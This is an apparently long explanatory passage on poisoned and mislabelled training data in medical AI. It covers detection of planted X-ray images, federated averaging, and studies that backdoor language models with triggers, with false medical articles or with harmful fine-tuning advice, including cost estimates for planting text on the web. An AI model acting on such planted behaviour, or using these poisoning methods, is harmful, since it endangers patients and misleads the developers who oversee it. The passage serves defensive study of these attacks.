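Tamang then looked for the planted images with two existing methods that examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an image. A poisoned network classifies a genuine normal X-ray as normal because the lungs look healthy, but a planted one because of the trigger, so their activations tend to differ. Activation clustering splits the training images of each class into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group if it holds at most 35 percent of the class. The spectral signature method finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and ranks images by how far they lie along it.

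With 471 planted images among the X-rays, clustering found between 466 and 471 of them in each run and flagged no genuine ones. But on CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the images planted, it found none, although the backdoor worked 97 percent of the time.

The 35 percent limit is the likely reason. If a class makes up a share q of the original data and planted images equal to a share p join it, then

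false share of the class = p / (q + p)

Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the photographs, so a 10 percent contamination rate makes half of the targeted class false. Normal images made up 26 percent of the X-ray data, so the same rate made only 28 percent of that class false, which is below the limit. A rare disease would be more like the CIFAR-10 case, since a modest number of planted images could match the number of genuine ones.

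Spectral signatures did little better than chance on the same photographs, and Tamang has no explanation for this. Combining the two methods didn't help there because both had failed. Clustering also wrongly flagged about 1,500 and 1,700 genuine photographs in two of the five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data. None of these tests involved an attacker trying to avoid detection. Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier work in which both methods failed against an attack that altered only labels, while a later method, SPECTRE, had moderate to high success.

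### Which images to relabel first

Detection of planted images does nothing for ordinary labelling errors, which only someone who rereads the image can correct. Experts can't reread a whole archive, so Bernhardt and colleagues rank the images with a score:

score = −log(probability the model gives to the current label) − entropy of the model's prediction

The first term is large when the model gives the label a low probability. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the list, because doctors would need several opinions to settle them. Suppose two X-rays are both labelled "healthy". If the model gives the first a 95 percent chance of an opacity, its score is 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. If it gives the second a 60 percent chance, the score is 0.92 − 0.67, or about 0.25. Doctors would look at the first X-ray well before the second. They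 add opinions on each image until one label has a majority, and the model can then be retrained on the corrected labels and used to rank the remaining images again.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this process on NoisyCXR, using the RSNA readings in place of doctors. They left out the entropy term there because it made little difference on X-rays. Raising the share of correct labels from about 87 to 90 percent took a third as many new opinions with the ranking as with images chosen at random. In random order, only one image in eight has a wrong label, and outvoting that label takes two new opinions, so each correction takes about nine opinions if the doctors are always right. With the ranking, each correction takes about three.

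The study reports gains in accuracy only for photographs. In the set of 5,000 with 30 percent wrong labels, relabelling about 1,600 images raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 64.1 percent to as much as 70.9 percent, or about 0.4 percentage points per 100 relabelled images. The network would have reached 73.6 percent with every label correct. In another test, on 50,000 photographs with 40 percent wrong labels, relabelling the 5,000 highest-ranked images corrected between 87 and 98 labels per 100 images, depending on the type of error. Relabelling images at random would have corrected about 40 per 100.

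Those 50,000 photographs were test data, which Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning first. They compared two networks whose true accuracies were 69.9 and 65.8 percent. On the uncorrected labels, the better network scored 45.9 percent and the worse one 46.5 percent, so a developer relying on those scores would have picked the worse network. Relabelling a tenth of the images put the better network ahead by less than 0.1 percentage points, and relabelling a fifth put it ahead by 0.6.

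Consistent errors that the model has learned end up near the bottom of the list, so some random checks would still be worthwhile. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* applies a similar method to surgical video, using a group of models instead of one. People then correct the 24,997 frames whose labels these models fit worst.

### Training methods that discount suspect labels

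Robust training does not require new labels from experts. In one method, co-teaching, two networks train together, and each selects the images whose labels it fits best for the other to train on. On the 5,000 photographs with 30 percent wrong labels, co-teaching reached 66.5 percent accuracy, compared with 64.1 percent for ordinary training. Another robust method, ELR, reached 67.0 percent. Relabelling a third of the images improved accuracy more, but the two approaches can be combined.

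*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on seven medical image datasets. Three of the datasets, including CheXpert, contain real labelling errors. The methods did substantially worse on these three, and also when a large share of labels was artificially corrupted. Many of them assume that a label is probably right if the network fits it early in training. But the network also fits images of rare diseases badly at first, because it has seen few of them, so a method may discard correct labels along with wrong ones, much as TRIM did with unusual warfarin patients. Ma and colleagues proposed a modification that sets a separate threshold for each disease, and it improved results on the datasets with real errors.

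### One faulty hospital among several

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their images. In federated learning, each hospital trains a shared model on its own images and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's weights. The server averages these updates, sends the new model back, and the process repeats. Nobody outside a hospital sees its labels, so mistakes in them are hard to find.

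With a plain average, one faulty hospital can shift the result by any amount. Suppose five hospitals send changes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for a weight and a sixth sends −9. The average is −1.25, which moves the weight in the wrong direction. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other four, which gives 0.275.

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight averaging rules on real medical data, including skin images from six centres but no chest X-rays. To save computing time, Malkani trained only the last layer of the image model. Malkani made each centre faulty in turn, either by flipping its labels or by having it send a manipulated update. On the skin images, the faults lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across diagnoses) by 9.4 points under plain averaging and by 2.2 to 5.5 points under robust rules.

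Some robust rules also lowered accuracy when every centre was honest. The median reached 44.3 percent on clean data, compared with 49.6 percent for plain averaging, so it may not be more accurate under attack even though it loses less. Centred clipping reached 49.4 percent on clean data. This rule shrinks any update that lies too far from a reference point, which limits a hospital's influence in the way that Huber regression limits a patient's.

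Developers often give larger hospitals more weight. This raised accuracy on clean data but made some robust rules useless. A weighted median takes the value at which the running total of the weights passes one half, so a centre with more than half the weight always supplies that value. One centre held 53.4 percent of the skin images used for training, and the other five therefore had practically no influence on the model. When the large centre was faulty, accuracy fell to about 12 percent under nearly every attack, which is no better than guessing. Malkani recommends using weights only after a rule has discarded the suspicious updates.

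A rule that ignores a faulty hospital also loses the benefit of its data. Malkani measured this loss separately from the effect of faulty updates by training without the largest skin centre. Under the unweighted median, leaving the centre out lowered performance by 7.5 points, and including its faulty updates lowered it by a further 3.8. Excluding a hospital can also hurt its own patients. On the skin images, the model's accuracy for a centre's patients dropped by up to 42 points when that centre took no part in the training.

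Robust averaging can also treat updates from unusual patients as faulty. In heart disease data from four hospitals, the most unusual updates came from the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 training patients. Its data were genuine, but the unweighted median gave it about half the influence it would have had if all four hospitals had counted equally. An attack can also exploit a robust rule. On the same data, when a faulty hospital kept its updates within the normal spread of the honest ones, accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital fell by 9.5 points under the median but only 0.3 points under plain averaging.

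## False medical articles in the data language models first learn from

Nobody can check the web text in a language model's pretraining data as closely as hospitals that train an image model together can check their images, because the hospitals at least know who supplied the images.

In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on how a very small amount of false medical text affects a language model. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of the study under the same title, describes a simulated attack in which the researchers added false text to a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, where the team works, identifies the dataset as the Pile, a large public collection of text. The false text included an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without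 anaesthesia.

### A thousandth of a percent

The false text made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens. According to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions then rose by 4.8 percent. They don't specify whether this is a relative increase or one in percentage points. If 10 percent of completions were harmful before, a relative increase would bring that to about 10.5 percent, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 14.8 percent. The figure applies to adversarial prompts, so it doesn't measure how often a doctor's ordinary questions would get worse answers.

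The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, probably because a benchmark has few questions on any one topic. Goh and colleagues add that common medical benchmarks mostly test recall with exam questions. They expect complex cases, in which a model has to produce a treatment plan in several steps, to be more likely to expose false knowledge. This is plausible, but they give no example of such a test exposing a poisoned model.

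### Checking answers against known facts

Alber and colleagues developed a defence that checks the model's output against a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. This doesn't repair the model, but NYU Langone reports that the check works with any language model, runs on consumer-grade hardware and takes almost no time.

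In a simulation, it caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, a measure called recall. Artsi and colleagues give its F1 score as 85.7 percent and its precision, the share of flagged passages that were harmful, as 81.3 percent. These numbers are slightly inconsistent, because a recall of 91.9 percent and an F1 score of 85.7 percent imply a precision of 80.3 percent.

At that precision, the check raises about 23 false alarms for every 92 harmful passages it catches. The ratio would be worse in a hospital if harmful answers are rarer there than in the test. If half of the test passages were harmful, the check flagged about 22.5 percent of the harmless ones. At that rate, among 10,000 answers of which 100 are harmful, it would catch 92 and wrongly flag about 2,230, and doctors would soon stop reading the warnings.

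Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, tested a separate program of this kind, FAITH, on ordinary medical answers instead of poisoned ones. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, splits the answer into short claims with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dry cough – is a symptom of – bronchiectasis".
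2. The program looks up both concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies and holds 3.4 million concepts with 23 million links. This step also matches different spellings of a term.
3. It finds the shortest path of links between the two concepts.
4. It scores the claim from −1 to 1. The score depends on how closely the links on the path match the claimed relation, and paths through very general concepts count for less.
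5. It averages the scores of all the claims.

The meaning of the links matters in step 4 because a drug can be linked as directly to a disease in which it is dangerous as to one it treats. FAITH's scores agreed with clinicians' judgments considerably better than earlier methods' scores did, and they distinguished between five language models of different ability on all four sets of medical questions.

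If the program can't find a concept in the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the average, so a claim about an invented disease would get no score. Claims with only three parts also have little room for numbers, so an answer that recommends the right drug at ten times the right dose might pass. The method's first step also relies on a language model, even though Zhou and colleagues cite Alber and colleagues as a reason not to let language models judge medical facts.

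### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned documents in the training data or on the number of poisoned documents. They kept that number fixed while increasing the size of the models and datasets.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for the best use of computing power, so the largest learned from about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount of data. In each of these eight set-ups, they put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions in the training data. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for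 a total of 72 models.

The planted documents gave the models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of text the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

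The planted documents had an average of 1,680 tokens each, so

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent

For the 600-million-parameter model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the data. Their share of the largest dataset was about 22 times smaller, and the backdoor worked just as well. At the rate Alber and colleagues used, the largest dataset would contain 2.6 million corrupted tokens, or about 1,550 documents of this length.

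In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and added a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. They varied the contamination rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. The backdoor had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of planted examples, however much clean text came in between.

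Fine-tuning gave the same result. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, comply with harmful requests. For a given number of planted examples, the backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 planted ones to push the success rate above 80 percent. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest.

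The number of planted examples needed for 80 percent success depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model's weights. When the researchers raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, that number fell from 90 to 20.

### Why the count can matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text. Another likely reason is that if the backdoor's trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, more clean text gives the model no evidence about what should follow the phrase.

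A false medical claim is different because true text about the same drug contradicts it, so the contamination rate, or at least the rate among texts about that drug, could matter more. No study has yet repeated the experiment with false medical claims, but one comes close. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of planting text that favours one brand over another, without any trigger. The brand pairs were Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. The researchers trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the favoured brand the higher probability.

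They set the contamination rate and didn't study the amount of planted text separately, but it can be worked out because their models learned from about 40 tokens per parameter. The table compares two models that received similar amounts at very different rates. The shifts are averages over the three pairs of brands, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Contamination rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning |
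|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 |

After pretraining, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, even though their share of the training data differed tenfold. This suggests that the amount matters for some opinions as well as for triggers. But the models also differed in size, and a preference for one brand contradicts less of the other training text than a false drug dose would.

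*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found cases in fine-tuning where clean data made an attack stronger. The attack aimed to make models answer Michael, but not other people, in German. In one run, 2,500 planted examples among 97,500 clean ones produced German answers 92 percent of the time, while 5,000 planted examples with no clean ones had no effect in ten passes through the data. When there were few planted examples, too much clean data weakened the attack again. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 planted examples but not from 400. A fixed count of planted examples therefore summarises the experiments by Souly and colleagues well, but it doesn't hold in general.

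### What later training removes

Before release, developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and this may weaken whatever an attacker planted earlier.

Souly and colleagues first continued pretraining Pythia on clean text. The German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. How fast it faded depended on how they had distributed the planted examples, but they tested too few patterns to find a rule. Clean data worked better in fine-tuning. When all the planted examples came at the start, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero.

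Training against the planted behaviour itself was much faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. But a developer can only write such examples after guessing what the attacker planted, which for a false claim about one drug means guessing the drug.

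The main challenge to the figure of 250 comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a more complex behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer issues an attacker's command when it encounters a trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put them through a full course of clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With 250 planted documents, the backdoor never worked at any size, although they ran each of these tests only once.

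The documents in the two studies differ in length, so their counts aren't directly comparable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, 50,000 documents made up 0.01 percent of 100 billion tokens, so each had about 200 tokens. Their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of what Souly and colleagues planted. Their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that test, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts when it had 32 attempts at each. The backdoor was still much weaker than the one that produced gibberish, but Hu and colleagues measured it after fine-tuning, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs before. It's unclear how much of the gap is due to the harder behaviour and how much to the fine-tuning.

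Clean training did not remove the backdoor at a contamination rate of 0.1 percent. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, the largest model issued the command in 50.9 percent of single attempts. Given 32 attempts per prompt, it issued the command at least once for 92.7 percent of prompts. After pretraining, it averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model.

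### False beliefs take more text

Gibberish or German output is easy to measure, but it differs from a false medical claim. A doctor would notice a page of random characters at once, whereas a wrong statement about a drug interaction is more dangerous because it looks like a normal answer.

Studies that train models on false facts suggest that making a model believe one takes more text than making it produce gibberish. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically began to treat a false fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible facts needed more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. Its rate of belief was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100 and 32 percent with 500, so most of the effect came from the first 100 documents. The two results differ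 widely, perhaps because the studies define belief differently. Both studies trained models that had already finished pretraining, so their document counts don't directly apply to false articles in a web-sized pretraining dataset.

Believing a false fact is also different from acting on it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each country's capital. A direct test then compared the probabilities the models gave to the true and false capitals. The other test was a game in which a fixed program had to pick the capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities.

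On the direct test, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements, but that increase understates the damage. With Gemma-2-9B, correct picks fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, while picks of the false capital rose by 10.3 points. Most of the new errors were cities that the false statements had never named as the capital, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city.

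A model can also answer a direct question correctly and still lead to wrong decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when tested directly. But those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. Training on true statements afterwards restored the direct answers but not the decisions. If the same is true of medical facts, asking a model whether two drugs interact wouldn't be enough to show that its treatment plans account for the interaction.

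Tian and Rizoiu also found one reason benchmark scores are hard to interpret. After training on a false claim about the spleen, a model scored 8.0 points lower on a broad test of knowledge. But the same amount of training on true statements lowered the score almost as much, and the false claim accounted for only 0.2 points of the drop. A developer who saw the lower score would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

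In a test with real misinformation, researchers trained a model on text that included Facebook posts exaggerating the number of arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The false posts made up only 1.76 percent of the text. In 15 of 36 answers about the fires, the model claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve questions didn't mention arson. Some answers repeated the story of the arrests without the false number, so a check that looked only for the number would have missed them.

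### What the filters let through

Planted text can do harm only if it gets into the training data. Developers of language models usually start with a huge copy of the web and remove most of it with automatic filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They simulated the comments on saved copies of web pages and posted nothing on real sites.

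Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the 181,857 pages they examined. Of the simulated comments, 71.9 percent survived the conversion of the page to plain text. The filters, which remove pages that are too short, repetitive, not in English or badly written, let 5.5 percent of the remainder through. The chance that a planted comment on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

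At this rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. Their estimate depends on one published set of filters, and large AI companies' private filters may be stricter or looser.

The filters were barely better at removing planted text than genuine text. Pages with genuine comments survived 7.2 percent of the time, not significantly different from the 5.5 percent for pages with planted text. This is unsurprising, because the filters measure how well a page is written, not whether it is true. A fluent false article about a drug should pass more easily than a clumsy true one.

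Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from strings meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. A developer could therefore block the attack Souly and colleagues studied but remain exposed to false medical articles.

Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. They haven't tested how well these measures work. Removing comments would also remove patients' descriptions of real side effects.

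A related idea is to prefer moderated sources. Artsi and colleagues report that about 27.4 percent of the medical concepts in the dataset used by Alber and colleagues came from unmoderated web sources. But moderated sources can also be corrupted. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text that a training dataset takes from Wikipedia.

Hospitals that buy a finished model can't filter its pretraining data. Goh and colleagues recommend that hospitals require developers to document where the data came from and how they selected it, as drug makers must for their ingredients. The researchers also recommend independent tests for backdoors before a model enters clinical use. Such tests look for triggers, however, so a model that gives false information without a trigger could pass them.

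### Larger models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues point out that the most advanced models are orders of magnitude larger and would cost far more to test than the team could afford. It is therefore unknown whether 250 documents, or any other number, would be enough to poison one of those models.

Experiments on smaller models found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor became stronger with size. After all the clean training, its success rate at 0.1 percent contamination was 13.1 percent for the smallest model, 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. Results also varied a lot between runs, from 24.4 to 83.5 percent for the middle model. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, planted brand preferences were weaker in larger models after fine-tuning. At the same contamination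 rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift from pretraining and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning data don't remove the backdoor because they never contain the trigger, but they do affect how a model answers ordinary questions about brands. False medical articles are more like the planted preferences, which would be reassuring if the trend continued. But Graf and colleagues trained models with at most 1.3 billion parameters and tested opinions that a model could express in a single comparison. Many developers now add a stage of training on mostly high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how planted text would fare in it.

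## Language models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice

Fine-tuning takes far less text than pretraining, sometimes only a thousand examples, so one person could write or replace all of it. Hospitals are exposed to corrupted data when they fine-tune a model on their own records, some of which are wrong, or when they download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this risk that uses breast cancer as its example. The researchers fine-tuned BioGPT, an open model trained on biomedical text, on 65,000 de-identified notes from the Mayo Clinic, then trained it further on fluent answers that named the wrong treatment. For diarrhoea during cancer treatment, a poisoned model recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder, instead of loperamide.

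The wrong treatments appeared much more often in the poisoned model's answers than in the clean model's, but the usual measures of text quality showed little sign of the poisoning. Perplexity fell from 38.7 to 22.1, an improvement by that measure. Overlap with the reference answers dropped from 1.00 to 0.73, although Das and colleagues describe the scores as similar. They don't report a contamination rate, so the study doesn't show how much poisoned data the attack needed.

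In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts into a model by directly editing about 1 percent of its weights. Unlike data corruption, direct editing leaves no false training record to find.

### Clean and poisoned training compared

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and used GPT-4 to shorten them from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. They trained models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200.

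Each note came with a normal answer and a harmful one for each of three tasks: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers were to argue against the vaccine, prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding) and order scans whether or not the patient needed them. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for the test patients.

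| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 88.1% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 43.3% | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 60.2% | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Clean training produced the dangerous combination for one patient in 200, and poisoned training for about 120.

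The results in the poisoned column appear to come from models trained only on harmful answers, a contamination rate of 100 percent. Yang and colleagues don't state the rate beside these figures, but they say the poisoned models in a related test were trained exclusively on such data. One reviewer objected that 100 percent was "quite extreme", according to Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*.

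The fair comparison for a poisoned model is a model fine-tuned on clean data, because fine-tuning changes a model's advice even when every training answer is sound. MRI recommendations rose by about 16 percentage points after clean fine-tuning, and the study doesn't explain why. The change was much larger in Llama-2 70B, an open model, which recommended the vaccine to 8.0 percent of patients before fine-tuning, 86.6 percent after clean fine-tuning and 2.5 percent after poisoned fine-tuning. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original would make the poisoning appear to have almost no effect.

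Yang and colleagues counted scan recommendations without judging whether each patient needed the scan, so some of the 97 percent who got an MRI recommendation presumably did need one, but others clearly did not. Some of the manipulated answers recommended MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers and ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease. The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published articles, so the harmful advice wasn't limited to patients from one hospital.

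Yang and colleagues conclude that newer models are no safer, but their results are mixed. After training on poisoned data, Llama-3.3 70B prescribed the dangerous combination to 94.5 percent of patients, compared with 80.6 percent for the older Llama-2 70B. However, GPT-4o prescribed it to 60.2 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for the older GPT-4.

Another reviewer noted that a contamination rate of 100 percent is implausible if a hospital trains a model on its own records, because an attacker would have to replace the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues replied that an attacker could fine-tune an open model privately and then offer it to others. In that case the attacker chooses every example, and the hospital never sees the training data.

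### How the harm grew with the share

Yang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of normal and harmful answers. In every task, a larger share of harmful answers led to more harmful advice. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75 percent of the examples were poisoned. For vaccination and ultrasound, it kept rising. In their published replies to Nature Communications reviewers, they add that complex medical tasks sometimes reach the full effect only at or near 100 percent. They conclude that such tasks need a higher concentration of poisoned examples than general ones.

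This is evidence against the idea that a small amount of poisoned data is always enough. But the point where the harm levels off isn't a safety limit, because the harm grows until then. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the contamination rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, because the two rose together. With 1,000 training notes, 75 percent contamination means about 750 poisoned examples.

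Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used a larger dataset and a wider range of questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of health advice, of which 10 to 90 percent were wrong. The wrong advice was obvious in some runs and subtle enough to sound reasonable in others. Another language model then graded GPT-4o's answers to new health questions. The table shows how many answers the grader rated dangerous.

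| Wrong examples in training | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong (about 100 answers graded) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 51 | 71 |
| Subtly wrong (50 answers graded) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 39 |

At 25 percent, the model had been trained on 1,500 wrong examples but gave no dangerous answers. The number of wrong examples alone didn't determine the outcome here, although it did in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues.

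A model that gives no dangerous answers to 100 test questions may still be unsafe. If its true rate of dangerous answers were 3 percent, which would be far too high for a hospital, it would still give none in about one such test in 20.

Ouyang and colleagues warn in their abstract that 10 to 25 percent wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance, which doesn't match the table. The best support for the claim is that the number of answers graded "excellent" fell from 92 for the original GPT-4o to 42 after training with 10 percent obviously wrong examples. However, the number was 44 with 25 percent wrong, so the wrong examples may not be the cause. Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct examples, so the drop could come from fine-tuning itself, for instance if the training answers were shorter or plainer than those GPT-4o normally writes.

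### Why a trace was not enough

In these experiments, normal and harmful answers compete. Suppose that a share s of the training answers for one kind of patient are harmful, and that the model gives such patients a harmful answer with probability q. The average training loss for these patients is then

−s × log(q) − (1 − s) × log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = s. If 10 percent of the answers are harmful, the model fits the data best by giving a harmful answer 10 percent of the time.

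Ouyang and colleagues set their models to pick the most probable word at every step. In a simplified picture, a harmful answer with a probability of 10 percent would then never appear, and one with a probability above 50 percent would always appear. Their results roughly follow this pattern, with few dangerous answers up to 50 percent and many above it. Chat programs often pick words with some randomness, so a model that passed this test could still occasionally give dangerous advice.

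When a trigger appears only in harmful examples, no clean answers compete with them, so s is 100 percent for those examples even if they make up a thousandth of the dataset. Clean examples can then strengthen the attack, because the model learns from them to give the harmful answer only after the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* shows this with a program that reads handwritten digits. The researchers planted 500 images with a white patch in the corner, all labelled "7", and the program misread 9.8 percent of patched images of other digits as a 7. When they added 9,000 clean images, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. In the same paper's experiments with a model that switches to German, clean data no longer strengthened the attack once the researchers removed the trigger.

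An ordinary topic can also act as a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Between 10 and 30 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The models gave some harmful answers to questions related to fish or the sea, but none to general questions. The medical equivalent might be a dataset in which only the advice for patients with kidney disease is harmful. Such an attack could need a much smaller share of the data than the one Yang and colleagues tested, which used harmful answers for every kind of patient.

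The attack is probably also harder because patients vary and the answers need explanations. A simple backdoor always produces the same output, but a model that advises against a vaccine has to explain how the vaccine could worsen a particular patient's condition. A reason that suits a patient with severe chronic illness may not suit one with allergies. Yang and colleagues stress that their harmful answers had to be convincing, unlike the fixed labels or phrases in earlier studies.

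But the need for a justification can't be the whole explanation. The harmful answers about tests recommended ultrasound, CT scans and X-rays together, but only ultrasound recommendations kept rising beyond 75 percent. Perhaps recommendations for CT scans and X-rays had less room to rise, since GPT-4o already recommended each of them to at least 60 percent of patients.

Outside medicine, small shares of harmful training data have weakened models' safety training even without an obvious trigger. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes an attack that hides harmful material inside ordinary training examples. The attack succeeded 51.5 percent of the time when 5 percent of the examples contained such material and 31.8 percent of the time at 1 percent. A robust training method, DR-SFT, lowered these figures to 29.6 and 16.3 percent. The unmodified examples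 probably had little to do with dangerous requests, so hardly anything in the data contradicted the harmful material.

### What the exams missed

Yang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o three standard medical tests. Each table cell gives the score after clean training, then the score after poisoned training.

| Training task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 81.9%, 78.9% | 73.6%, 69.9% | 64.3%, 62.3% |
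| Prescribing | 80.8%, 80.2% | 73.1%, 71.7% | 67.7%, 61.2% |
| Ordering tests | 80.2%, 81.5% | 72.4%, 72.7% | 61.6%, 64.3% |

The poisoned models scored an average of 1.4 points lower than their clean counterparts on the three exams, while vaccine recommendations fell by 79 points. The models trained to order needless scans scored slightly higher than their clean counterparts on all three exams.

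Two of the drops are too large to be chance alone. The vaccination model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA, where the standard error of the difference is about 1.0, and the prescribing model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA, where it is about 2.1. The researchers could detect these drops only because they had trained a clean model for comparison, which a hospital that downloads a model does not have. A PubMedQA score of 61.2 percent would not look suspicious, since one of the clean models scored 61.6.

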